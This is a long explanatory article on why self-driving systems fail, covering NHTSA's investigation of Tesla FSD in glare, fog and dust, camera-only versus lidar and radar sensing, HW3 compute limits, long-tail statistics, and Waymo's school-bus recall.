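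The agency wants to know how many examples of fog, glare and dust the warning system's training data contained, how accurate the system was, and where Tesla set the threshold for a warning. If the system had trained on very few dusty scenes, a learning shortfall could plausibly explain why it missed dust. If it had trained on many and still failed, Tesla would need to look harder at the cameras, the network and the threshold. A badly chosen threshold would be an ordinary fault, since Tesla could fix it by changing one setting.

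The agency also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and then to alert the driver. At 67 miles per hour a car covers 30 metres a second, so even a correct warning may come too late. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and what testing Tesla did on how drivers would respond.

Tesla's public statements make it harder to treat refusing to drive as a normal part of the design, because they imply that the system never needs to stop for poor visibility. The letter quotes a company post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, saying that it "can operate in all conditions".

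Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that an engineering analysis can lead to a recall or end without a finding of a defect. Land Line found 55 documents on the agency's page for the case, nearly all either fully redacted or containing Tesla's requests for redaction. In October 2026, the timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still listed the March upgrade as the latest step.

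Tesla's newest software may provide a useful comparison. Version 15, which the company began releasing to early testers in November 2026, has a new image-processing network and changes how the car handles its speed in bad weather, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Tesla claims the new network improves the rate of critical interventions 25-fold, but gives no separate figure for glare, fog or dust. If cars with the same cameras handled those conditions much better with the new software, the sensors could not have caused all the old failures.

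### The opposite error

NHTSA earlier investigated what drivers call phantom braking, in which a car brakes when nothing is in the way. Owners of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars typically reported that the car slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds at highway speed. Many said it happened in sunshine, with shadows on the road. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) says that some patterns in Tesla's data aligned with the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

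Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. The agency had received 314 complaints when it opened the case that February. It received only 45 reports in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. It had identified no collisions, and it closed the case in June 2026 without requiring any action.

Owners reported far less phantom braking in cars that still had no working radar, but this doesn't rule out a sensor limit. The agency doesn't say what caused the decline, and it notes that complaints tended to follow publicity. Tesla could also have reduced needless braking by making the system brake less readily. In the washed-out example, a car that never braked would make no needless stops, but it would hit every obstacle.

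In its July letter, NHTSA asked about this trade-off, requesting counts of correct detections, false alarms and missed hazards for each update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility. The public can't yet see whether one error replaced another. If both false alarms and missed hazards fell, Tesla's software got better at using the images, but if missed hazards rose as false alarms fell, Tesla may only have moved the threshold.

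### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Musk's best-known argument for relying on cameras is that people drive by sight, so cameras should be enough. The argument has some force because people drive well in most conditions without measuring distances by laser, so the light reaching a car usually contains enough information to drive by. Tesla's cameras also cover several directions at once, which no driver can do.

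But a camera may not record everything an eye would, and a driver can lower a sun visor or move their head to see past the glare. People also crash in fog and low sun, so matching human sight would not be enough for a company that promises to do better than human drivers. The argument also doesn't establish whether software that could match a human driver would fit on a car's computer.

Tesla also has practical reasons for its choice. Kilian Weinberger, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told IEEE Spectrum in 2021 that cameras are "dirt cheap" compared with lidar. That lets Tesla install them in every car it sells and collect recordings from all those cars. He also thought cameras had narrowed the gap with lidar in measuring depth. Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI at Tesla, said a camera-only system trained on more than 1.5 petabytes of video significantly outperformed the company's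 previous combination of cameras and radar.

Musk went further in private messages to Electrek's editor, saying cameras had become so good that adding radar would make the car less safe. He thought radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. Yet he also conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), but said no such radar existed. The editor pointed him to high-definition radars already available, and Musk did not respond to that point.

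These statements are compatible if the first is about Tesla's software and the second is about what better software and sensors could do. An extra sensor can never raise the least possible error R*, because ideal software could ignore it. Real software may do worse with the extra sensor, though, if it has not been trained when to rely on each one. The poor radar in the table, for example, catches nearly every obstacle but produces about a thousand needless stops for each hit it prevents. If Tesla's old radar was like that, dropping it could have improved the car even though the software lost useful information. The rise in phantom braking complaints around the same time suggests that the switch went less smoothly than Musk's account implies.

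Supporters of using several kinds of sensor argue that one can catch what another misses. Marc Pollefeys, a professor at ETH Zurich who has worked on camera-based self-driving, told IEEE Spectrum that three different sensors are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake at once. If each missed one obstacle in 1,000 and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss only one obstacle in a billion. Thick fog weakens the assumption of independence because it scatters both sunlight and laser light, so a camera and a lidar may fail together, although radar's longer waves pass through fog more easily. The software also has to use what the sensors detect. Cruise's software failed to do so when a car's lidar detected a bus and the car still hit it.

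The public evidence does not settle how much radar would have helped in Tesla's nine crashes. Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document, "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek thinks the document almost certainly shows that radar catches hazards that cameras miss, but nobody outside Tesla and the agency has seen it, and the title alone is weak evidence.

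### Blaming the cameras too soon

In March 2025 the YouTube creator Mark Rober drove a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot towards a wall painted to look like the road behind it. The car went through the wall. A car with lidar stopped in time. This test alone does not show that cameras cannot tell a painted road from a real one.

Another YouTube creator, Kyle Paul, then tested FSD on a similar wall. A Model Y with Tesla's older HW3 computer did not react to it either, but a Cybertruck with a newer computer, cameras and software stopped. FSD in the Cybertruck uses cameras alone, so its cameras must have recorded enough to reveal the wall, at least in that light and with that painting.

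The car's movement is one possible clue that the road ahead is painted on a wall. When the car goes from 60 metres to 30 metres from the wall, everything in the painting appears to double in size. A real tree 300 metres away would appear to grow by only about 11% over the same distance. Software should therefore be able to tell the painting from a real road using a few seconds of video, even though a single photograph might fool it.

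The Cybertruck and the Model Y had different computers, cameras and software, so the Cybertruck's success does not show what was wrong with the Model Y. Finding out would require changing one of these at a time. The lidar car's success also does not show that the first Tesla lacked the necessary information, since lidar can make a problem easier without being the only way to solve it.

News coverage can make the same mistake. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Autopilot Still Sucks Because Elon Only Wants To Use Cameras* blames cameras for crashes that the Wall Street Journal investigated. But it also quotes Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who gives the example of an overturned double trailer that the system failed to recognise because it had not trained on pictures of one. That is a learning shortfall if more such pictures would fix it. Lidar might also prevent the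 crash, by showing that something large is in the way even if the software cannot identify it.

### The computer as a limit

Even when the sensors record everything necessary, the car's computer has to work out what to do in time. This limits how large a network it can usefully run, Anguelov told Understanding AI. Larger networks did better in several scaling experiments, so a small onboard computer may keep a company from using in its cars what it has learned to do in a data centre.

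Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a computer can move data in and out of memory, often limits how fast a network can run. Suppose a network takes up 10 gigabytes and the computer must read all of it each time it chooses a path. A car with a bandwidth of 400 gigabytes a second can choose a path 40 times a second, while a car with one eighth of that bandwidth can choose only five times. At 67 miles per hour, the first car travels 75 centimetres between decisions and the second travels 6 metres. To make decisions as often as the first, the second car would need a network of 1.25 gigabytes, which might model driving less accurately.

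These numbers are invented, but the eightfold gap comes from Elon Musk. On an earnings call in April 2026, he said HW3 cannot drive unsupervised because it has one eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth. He called memory bandwidth the "choke point", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Confirms HW3 Lacks Unsupervised FSD Capability; Plans Hardware Upgrades and “Micro-Factories”* (2026).

Tesla had long told customers the opposite. Electrek (2026) reports that in 2016, before HW3 existed, Tesla said all the cars it was producing had "full self-driving hardware", and that it charged as much as $15,000 for the software. Tesla installed HW3 from early 2019 to early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026), and also told buyers that those cars had all the hardware they needed. It changed its wording in a shareholder letter for the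 third quarter of 2025, about half a year before Musk's admission. Tesla now offers HW3 owners who bought FSD a discounted trade-in or a hardware upgrade.

The admission is fairly credible because it is expensive for Tesla. About 4 million cars would need new equipment to drive unsupervised, and the company faces class-action lawsuits in several countries. But the admission is an engineering judgement, not a proof like the information test. Engineers can shrink a network by storing its parameters less precisely, or by training a small network to copy a large one, and Tesla has released a reduced version 14, called "Lite", for HW3 cars. Tesla evidently does not expect such methods to make the old computer good enough for driverless operation. Someone else might find a more efficient design, but more training data would probably not fix the problem.

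The cameras complicate this explanation because, according to Quartz (2026), the 4 million cars need new cameras as well as new computers. The old cameras may record too little, or the newer network may be built for images from the new ones. Comparing version 14 on new cars with the Lite version on old ones would therefore not isolate the effect of the computer. A better test would run the full and reduced networks on the same recordings and count the situations that only the full network handles correctly.

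Tesla now says that HW3's successor, HW4 (also called AI4), is sufficient for unsupervised driving, according to Electrek (2026). *Tesla admits HW3 isn't enough for FSD, will set up micro factories* (Ro, 2026) reports that the company is also planning a revised version of AI4 with 32 gigabytes of memory per chip instead of 16. The revision does not prove that AI4 falls short, since Tesla may want room for larger networks that drive better than the required minimum. But Tesla made the same claim about HW3 for years before withdrawing it, so a low crash rate in driverless cars with AI4 would be much better evidence than Tesla's assurance.

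## Does a steady supply of new situations defeat learning from data?

A car with good enough sensors and a fast enough computer can still encounter something that wasn't in its training recordings, such as a parade or a person carrying a stop sign. These situations are known as the long tail. Elon Musk has estimated how many miles of driving are needed to learn it, while his critics answer that new situations will keep appearing however far the cars drive. Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that the tail is long, but they disagree about how much of the risk comes from the rarest situations and how well a network can handle a situation that wasn't in its training data.

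### Ten billion miles

In January 2026, just after Tesla missed Musk's target of offering unsupervised driving by the end of 2025, he wrote on X that "roughly 10 billion miles of training data is needed to achieve safe unsupervised self ...", as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). He explained that reality has a "super long tail of complexity". He had earlier indicated that 6 billion miles would be enough, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026).

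Tesla's customers covered that distance quickly, driving about 6 million miles with FSD in 2021 and 4.25 billion in 2025, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026). Carscoops reported that the running total on Tesla's safety page passed 10 billion in May 2026, including about 3.7 billion in cities. By late November it was 18.0 billion, including 7.17 billion in cities, according to the Hindi-language Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*. Yet the version 15 software in customers' cars was still labeled "Supervised" in December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026).

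This doesn't refute Musk, because he said that 10 billion miles were needed, not that they would be enough. But that makes his figure a weak prediction, since no delay after 10 billion miles can count against it. Tesla began removing the monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026, before the total had reached 8 billion miles. Either those cars were not yet safe enough, or driving in a few cities takes less data than driving everywhere.

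The total is also a poor measure of training data. According to Amar Ujala, Tesla's cars report their trip mileage and driving mode when they shift into park, and the counter adds up those reports. The total does not measure how much video Tesla saved or used. It also combines miles from every version of the software, so it is weak evidence of how safely the current version drives.

Driverless miles are far scarcer. Amar Ujala reported that Tesla's robotaxi counter passed 6 million miles on November 24. Eight days later, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, and it was unclear whether this included supervised driving. The two figures probably used different definitions, because otherwise the fleet would have driven half a million miles a day in between.

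### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, described progress as a "march of nines" on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. He said that each nine takes the same amount of work, and that his team got through two or three in about five years. He also recalled taking a flawless Waymo demonstration ride around 2014 and thinking the product was very close.

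If each nine takes an amount of work W, the failure rate after a total amount of work w is

failure rate = 10^(−w/W)

Karpathy's account is much more hopeful than the measured scaling laws. Under the open-loop law that Zheng and colleagues fitted, each further nine would take about 200,000 times as much data. Even if error were inversely proportional to the amount of data, each nine would take ten times as much. The two accounts are compatible if "work" includes new networks and training methods as well as recordings. Karpathy's account is therefore a reason for optimism about Tesla's engineering, but little evidence that a certain number of miles will be enough on their own.

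Tenfold increases in driving data are also getting harder to achieve. Tesla's yearly FSD mileage grew about 700-fold between 2021 and 2025, or nearly three tenfold increases. In November 2026 the fleet was adding about 43 million miles a day. At that pace, it would take about ten years to reach 180 billion miles, ten times the current total.

The number of nines also depends on the unit. Owners logged one critical intervention every 1,996 miles with version 14, which means that 99.95% of miles passed without one. For ten-mile trips, the share is 99.5%, so the same car has three nines when measured by the mile and two when measured by the trip. A claim that a system needs "two more nines" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which failures it covers and what counts as one attempt.

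### Always something new

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that present methods can achieve full self-driving. After a robotaxi got stuck in concrete in 2023, he wrote in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, "No matter how much data these things are trained on, there's always something new." He had made the same argument in 2016 with the example of a parade. He said that a person with little experience of parades sees the crowd and decides to wait, while a network may be confused because the crowd does not resemble the individual people in its training data. In 2022 he wrote that full self-driving would remain a "pipe dream" until someone solved this problem of outliers.

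Marcus is almost certainly right that there will always be something new, but this is true for human drivers too. Safety depends on how often new situations arise and how often the car mishandles them. Marcus acknowledged in 2023 that snow and rain had become less of a problem than in 2016, so better software can handle some outliers. Waymo's long driverless record also suggests this, but its cars drive only in selected areas, and Marcus was writing about cars that could go anywhere.

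Missy Cummings makes a related argument in IEEE Spectrum, that a network can estimate probabilities without being able to judge whether its estimates are good enough to act on. She describes a Cruise robotaxi that chose a feasible path for a left turn in June 2022, then braked hard halfway through and stopped in the intersection. It had predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn, although the Prius was going too fast to turn. The Prius hit it, and people in both cars were injured.

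A left turn across traffic is not a rare situation, though, so this crash is weak evidence about the long tail. A simple check on how sharply a car can turn at a given speed might have ruled out the bad guess without any new data. Cummings' stronger point is that a network can't learn a new phenomenon until examples have become common enough to enter its training data. The Cruise car that hit an articulated bus in March 2023, for example, had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. A fleet that moves to a city with different buses can have the same kind of problem, and more driving in the old city would not prepare it.

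### Two worlds with the same error rate

Marcus and Cummings do not say how much of the risk comes from rare situations. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineering professor, offered a way to think about this in his 2018 talk *Software Risk and Autonomy*. He imagined a company that tests its cars for a billion miles and meets one unsafe surprise every million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the company sees each about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, it sees only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

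The argument can be worked through with smaller numbers. Suppose that in two worlds a car meets one surprise every 100,000 miles:

- In the first world there are 10 kinds of surprise, and the car meets each kind once per million miles.
- In the second world there are 10,000 kinds, and the car meets each kind once per billion miles.

Suppose also that the company permanently cures every kind of surprise the first time its cars meet it. If kind i occurs at a rate p_i per mile, the chance of not having met it after m miles is e^(−p_i m). The rate of surprises that remains is therefore

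R(m) = Σ p_i e^(−p_i m)

After 10 million miles, the rate of surprises in the first world has fallen to e^(−10), or about 0.005%, of its original value, so the cars there meet one only about every 2 billion miles. In the second world, the rate is still e^(−0.01), or about 99%, of the original. The company there has found and fixed about 100 kinds of surprise, but its cars still meet a new one every 101,000 miles.

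The table adds a third world with 10 million kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once per trillion miles.

| Kinds of surprise | Miles per surprise of each kind | Rate left after 10 million miles | Rate left after 10 billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million | 0.005% | Practically none |
| 10,000 | 1 billion | 99% | 0.005% |
| 10 million | 1 trillion | 99.999% | 99% |

Musk's 10 billion miles would be plenty in the second world and nearly useless in the third. A real tail probably includes kinds of surprises of every rarity. If each of the three worlds supplied a third of all surprises, 10 million miles would remove about a third, and removing two-thirds would take 10 billion. We therefore can't tell much from mileage alone about how close a company is to finishing.

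Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. This ceiling also complicates the distinction between a learning shortfall and a structural limit. In the third world, each kind of surprise is a learning shortfall, because one encounter is enough to fix it. But the total rate of surprises is a structural limit for a company that can't drive trillions of miles, unless it changes how its system learns.

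The calculation assumes that every repair works and that each one fixes only one kind of surprise. If some repairs fail, the outlook is worse. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman now warns that training meant to fix a rare case may not work, and suspects that end-to-end systems make bad behaviour harder to correct. The outlook is much better if a repair also prevents errors that the cars have not yet made.

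### Estimating what remains unseen

Nobody knows how many kinds of surprise there are, but a company can estimate how much of the risk it has yet to see. The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next error is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N

where N is the number of errors seen so far and n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

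To see why it works, suppose that kind i makes up a share q_i of all errors. Among N errors, the expected number of kinds that occur exactly once is

Σ N q_i (1 − q_i)^(N−1)

Dividing by N gives Σ q_i (1 − q_i)^(N−1), the chance that an error is of a kind not seen in the N − 1 errors before it. When N is large, this chance is nearly the same whether we count N − 1 earlier errors or N.

We can use the estimate to tell the invented worlds apart. Suppose a car drives 10 million miles without any software fixes and meets about 100 surprises. In the first world, it will have met each kind about ten times, so almost no kind will have appeared just once and the estimate will be close to zero. In the second world, about 99 of the 100 surprises will be the only ones of their kind, so the estimate will be about 99%. The software must stay the same throughout, because if the company fixed each kind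 of surprise as soon as it appeared, no kind could appear twice and the estimate would be 100% in every world.

Timothy B. Lee found eight mistakes in videos of the first Austin rides, and they show how the method works and how easily it fails. Three were sudden braking and two were bad places to let passengers out. The other three (the wrong lane, the reversing UPS vehicle and the parked car) were each the only one of their kind, so the estimate is 3/8, or 38%.

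That figure deserves very little weight. Even treated as an ordinary sample proportion, which it only roughly is, three in eight is consistent with anything from 9% to 76% at 95% confidence. The estimate depends even more on how the mistakes are grouped. The three cars that braked did so in different situations, and the two bad stopping places also differed. Counting each of these separately makes all eight mistakes unique and raises the estimate to 100%. But the wrong lane could also be grouped with the bad stopping places, as errors about where the car should be, and the UPS vehicle with the parked car, as trouble with a nearby vehicle. Then no kind of mistake occurs only once, and the estimate falls to zero.

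A company with thousands of logged errors could define its error categories in advance and get a much more useful figure. It would still have to account for harm, because a new kind of awkward stop matters less than a new way to hit a pedestrian. Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. Someone who studied a million Powerball tickets would probably never see a grand prize, even though that outcome matters most to players.

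Koopman counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, and says that a car that makes a mistake without an equipment defect has by definition met one. A mistake caused by a badly chosen speed setting would therefore count as meeting an edge case, so a long list of edge cases in this sense can't show that errors come from rare situations.

### When one lesson covers many situations

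People do not need to meet every kind of surprise to drive safely. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 720,000 miles, so 10 billion miles is about 14,000 driving lifetimes. Fred Lambert argues in Electrek that the best human drivers have not met every possible scenario but can still handle a wide range of them safely. He doubts that any mileage figure will show when Tesla's software has reached that level.

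Many rare situations are new combinations of ordinary things. Koopman describes a pedestrian with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Pedestrians, poles and stop signs are in every sensible training set, but this combination may not be. Just 30 such features can form 4,060 different groups of three.

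Combinations lengthen the tail of rare situations, but a network could handle new combinations if it learned the parts separately and put them together. Zheng and colleagues tested this in their study with Li Auto. They sorted their recordings into 23 types of scenario and removed two (steering around an obstacle on a highway and waiting to turn) from the training data. They trained networks on 50,000, 700,000 and 2 million demonstrations of the other 21 types. The test scenes did not overlap with any of those types.

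With 50,000 demonstrations, the network's path was further from the human driver's in the two unfamiliar types of scene than in similar familiar scenes. The gap narrowed quickly as the training data grew, and the network eventually did better at steering around highway obstacles, the first unfamiliar type, than in the familiar scenes used for comparison. Zheng and colleagues think that it combined high-speed driving with steering around obstacles at low speed, both of which it had seen. For the second type, it could combine turning with queuing at red lights.

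This result contradicts the assumption that a car can handle only the kinds of surprise it has already met. But the test was open-loop and covered only two kinds, both of which combine familiar manoeuvres in a fairly obvious way. A worker holding a stop sign is harder, because the car has to understand that the sign now means something different.

Zheng and colleagues also found that small amounts of targeted data reduced errors in rare scenes. They kept the training set at 2 million demonstrations but included 2,569 of a car joining a main road or highway from a side road, up from 643. The average error in those scenes fell by about a quarter. If the 2,569 demonstrations were of average length, they add up to only about 19 hours of driving. For one kind of lane change, going from 4,972 to 21,836 demonstrations cut the error by a third. A company that knows which situations its data lacks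 can therefore make progress without billions more miles, although this does not help with situations that nobody has thought of.

Even modest generalisation would greatly change the result of the two-worlds calculation. Suppose that in the second world each repair also fixes 1% of the kinds of surprise the cars have not yet met. After 10 million miles, about 50% of the original rate would remain instead of 99%. If each repair fixed 10% of them, only about 9% would remain. The dispute over the long tail is therefore largely about how many of these unmet kinds of surprise each repair fixes, and nobody has published that figure for a car on the road.

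Errors can also share a cause. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn that some failures are "neither random nor independent". Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data lacked rain and construction zones. That one gap could cause errors with both roadworkers and children in raincoats, which might appear as separate kinds of error in a list of incidents. Adding examples of people in yellow clothing to the training data might fix both.

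Hidden causes make testing less reliable, however. Koopman and colleagues cite the "pesticide paradox", in which correcting software until it passes a set of tests removes only the bugs that those tests can find. A car that passes every simulated encounter with a pedestrian in dark clothing may still fail to detect a pedestrian in yellow.

### Can general reasoning fill the gaps?

Some engineers hope that general-purpose AI models will supply the missing common sense. In the interview with Karpathy, Patel suggested that models trained on large amounts of text and images can already respond to someone waving a car down the road, so nobody would need to train a car for that case. Karpathy replied that it was unclear how much such models can do without extra training, and that they are still fallible and have many gaps.

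NVIDIA's research page *Autonomous Vehicles* lists an October 2025 project, Alpamayo 1, which aims to connect reasoning with the prediction of driving actions so that cars generalise to the long tail of rare situations. Such a car might work out from a hi-vis vest and a construction zone that a worker controls the stop sign, even if it had never seen that combination. A convincing test of whether this works on the road would leave whole kinds of situation out of the training data, including those that require understanding as well as steering, and then let the system drive through them. The reasoning would also have to run on the car's computer in time for the car to act.

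Koopman expects that using generative AI to create training examples of rare combinations will help with some of them but won't be enough, because generative models work from statistics too. He thinks catching enough edge cases is "easily a decade away", if it can be done at all.

### Recognising a surprise and asking for help

A car does not have to understand every new situation if it can recognise that something is wrong. Koopman once saw a person at the side of a road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowed down because the scene looked odd. The dog was straining against a cable leash that he could not see. He had not learned to look for leashes across roads, but slowing down gave him time to work out what was happening.

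Robotaxi companies get some of the same benefit from remote assistants, who advise the car when it is unsure. Suppose a car recognises 90% of surprises in time, and an assistant safely resolves all the ones it recognises. Unhandled surprises then fall from one per 100,000 miles to one per million, whether there are 10 kinds of surprise or 10 million. Unlike repairs, this method helps even if the car never meets the same kind of surprise again.

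Using an assistant depends heavily on the car recognizing when it needs help, and Koopman notes that machine learning tends to be overconfident in exactly those cases. The assistant also has to understand the scene, which can take tens of seconds, and may make a mistake the car can't detect. If the assistant wrongly says a traffic light is green, the car may drive into the intersection on red.

Remote help can also fail for many cars at once. Cummings describes 20 Cruise vehicles that lost their connection to the operations centre and trapped a driver in a traffic jam. Koopman warns that a power cut could leave large numbers of robotaxis needing help at the same moment. An average rate of requests would not show whether a company has enough staff to handle such a surge.

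Remote assistance makes it harder to tell how much of the long tail a company's software has learned. Karpathy told Patel that companies still rely on people but have "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". A low crash rate could come from software that handles new situations well, or from software that handles them badly but requests help in time. To tell these apart, outsiders would need to know how often the cars request help, and whether they do so less often in new situations as the training data grows.

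## What does it show when an error returns after a repair?

Every repair to a self-driving system also tests an explanation of the error. The company changes what it believes is the cause, and the error then disappears, returns or takes another form. The result is easiest to interpret when nothing else changed at the same time, which happens in research but rarely in a software release.

### Adding examples in measured doses

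The targeted-data test by Zheng and colleagues comes closest to a controlled experiment. They added examples of two kinds of rare scene, a lane change and joining a larger road, while keeping the total amount of training data fixed. They also tested an intermediate number of added examples for each kind, so one can see how the error changes with the number added.

| Scene | Training examples | Average path error | Change from the start |
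|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 4,972 | 0.788 | |
| Lane change | 7,218 | 0.711 | −9.7% |
| Lane change | 21,836 | 0.529 | −32.9% |
| Joining a larger road | 643 | 0.786 | |
| Joining a larger road | 1,485 | 0.653 | −16.9% |
| Joining a larger road | 2,569 | 0.593 | −24.6% |

Zheng and colleagues describe the two steps as doubling and quadrupling the examples, but the first step multiplied the lane-change examples by 1.5 and the joining examples by 2.3. They also report the last improvement as 22.8%, although the errors they list imply 24.6%.

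The error fell at every step. For lane changes it followed a power law closely, with an exponent of −0.28 over the first step and −0.27 over the second. This steady fall as examples were added indicates a learning shortfall. If the sensors had not shown where the lanes led, or a wrong map entry had caused the error, more examples would have made no difference. If the network had been too small, the gains should have faded as examples were added. The size of the training set can't explain the improvement, because it stayed the same throughout.

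The repair also took only 16,864 extra lane-change examples, less than 1% of the training set. Under the law the researchers fitted to the average error, getting the same improvement by adding data of every kind would take about eight times as much data, or nearly 17 million demonstrations.

Three data points can't rule out an error floor further down, though, and the researchers set no acceptable rate for either error. The test was also open-loop, meaning the network wasn't driving. A car that starts a lane change a second late may stay close to the human driver's path on average and still miss its exit. Zheng and colleagues suspect that once a network copies human paths fairly well, further small gains in accuracy matter less for safety. Showing that the repair works on the road would require counting missed lane changes at each dose while the network drives.

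### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Repairs on public roads are much harder to interpret. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses in Austin and Atlanta that had stopped with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo explained one cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's software has features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. These features did not cause this problem until a release dated August 20 changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the path.

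Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while studying a rise in these events. Between November 5 and 17, the company sent every car an update that made it prioritize waiting for a school bus over clearing the bus's path. On this account, the error was an ordinary fault, a conflict between two parts of the software, and fixing it did not require more driving data. But the update also included other improvements for school buses, so even if the errors had stopped completely, that would not have confirmed this explanation.

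The stated cause accounts for only some of the violations. Waymo tied 12 citations to it, all between September 25 and November 14. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025) reports that the Austin school district's police had cited Waymo 20 times by December 1. At least eight citations therefore had another cause, or one that Waymo had not traced. Waymo explained an incident in Atlanta differently, saying that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that the car could not see its lights or stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. Even if the signals were hidden, a stopped school bus is a good reason to wait.

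The violations continued, but some of the early ones are weak evidence of whether the repair worked. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the Austin district complained that five of its first 19 violations came after Waymo described its software updates in a letter of November 5. The rollout continued until November 17, so the cars involved may not have had the update yet. *Feds ask Waymo* dates the same five violations after November 17, which is hard to believe because the district wrote its complaint only three days later, on November 20.

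By mid-January the district's total had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Assuming, as a rough estimate, that the first 19 violations fell within 13 school weeks and the next five within five school weeks, an update that did nothing would still be followed by five or fewer violations about 31% of the time. An update that completely fixed the fault behind the 12 traced citations, all of them in Austin, but affected no other cause would be followed by five or more about 22% of the time. The totals are therefore about equally consistent with an update that did nothing and one that completely fixed that fault.

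Descriptions of the later violations are more informative. On December 1 the bus had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute before the Waymo passed it, district police told FOX Business, so the signal did not start too late for the car to stop. On December 19 a car slowed without fully stopping while an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. That looks much like the first event Waymo traced to the recalled fault, in which a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then continued. The old fault may have remained, or another cause may have produced the same movement.

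The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, gives a much clearer explanation of the January 12 violation. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

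This was an ordinary fault, different from the one in the recall, because the assistant gave a wrong answer. That answer may also hide a learning shortfall. The weather was clear and the bus had strobing lights and two stop arms out, so if the software needed help to recognise the signals, it may have learned from too few buses. But Waymo's cars may instead ask for confirmation routinely.

Waymo seems to have suspected a gap in its data. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met the district in December to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". The session used two Waymo cars and seven buses of different makes, according to School Transportation News. If Waymo trained on the recordings and its software then recognised bus signals more reliably, that would be a targeted-data experiment like the one at Li Auto.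 Waymo has said only that its performance improved after the November update, which came before the session.

Austin's school district thinks people learn faster than Waymo's cars. About 98% of the drivers it cites never get a second citation, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a fleet with shared software encounters far more school buses than any single driver does. Waymo's safety chief said its cars encounter them thousands of times a week across the country, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. But the district does have a point, because a faulty rule in shared software will keep causing violations in every car until someone finds it.

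In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of the repair, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency wants to know whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the agency's incident totals are confidential.

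Most of the incidents could have happened after the update even if the rate had dropped sharply, because the period since the update is much longer than the period before it. But Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If that also means few incidents since March, most of the incidents after the update happened within about 15 weeks of it, and the rate can't have dropped much at first.

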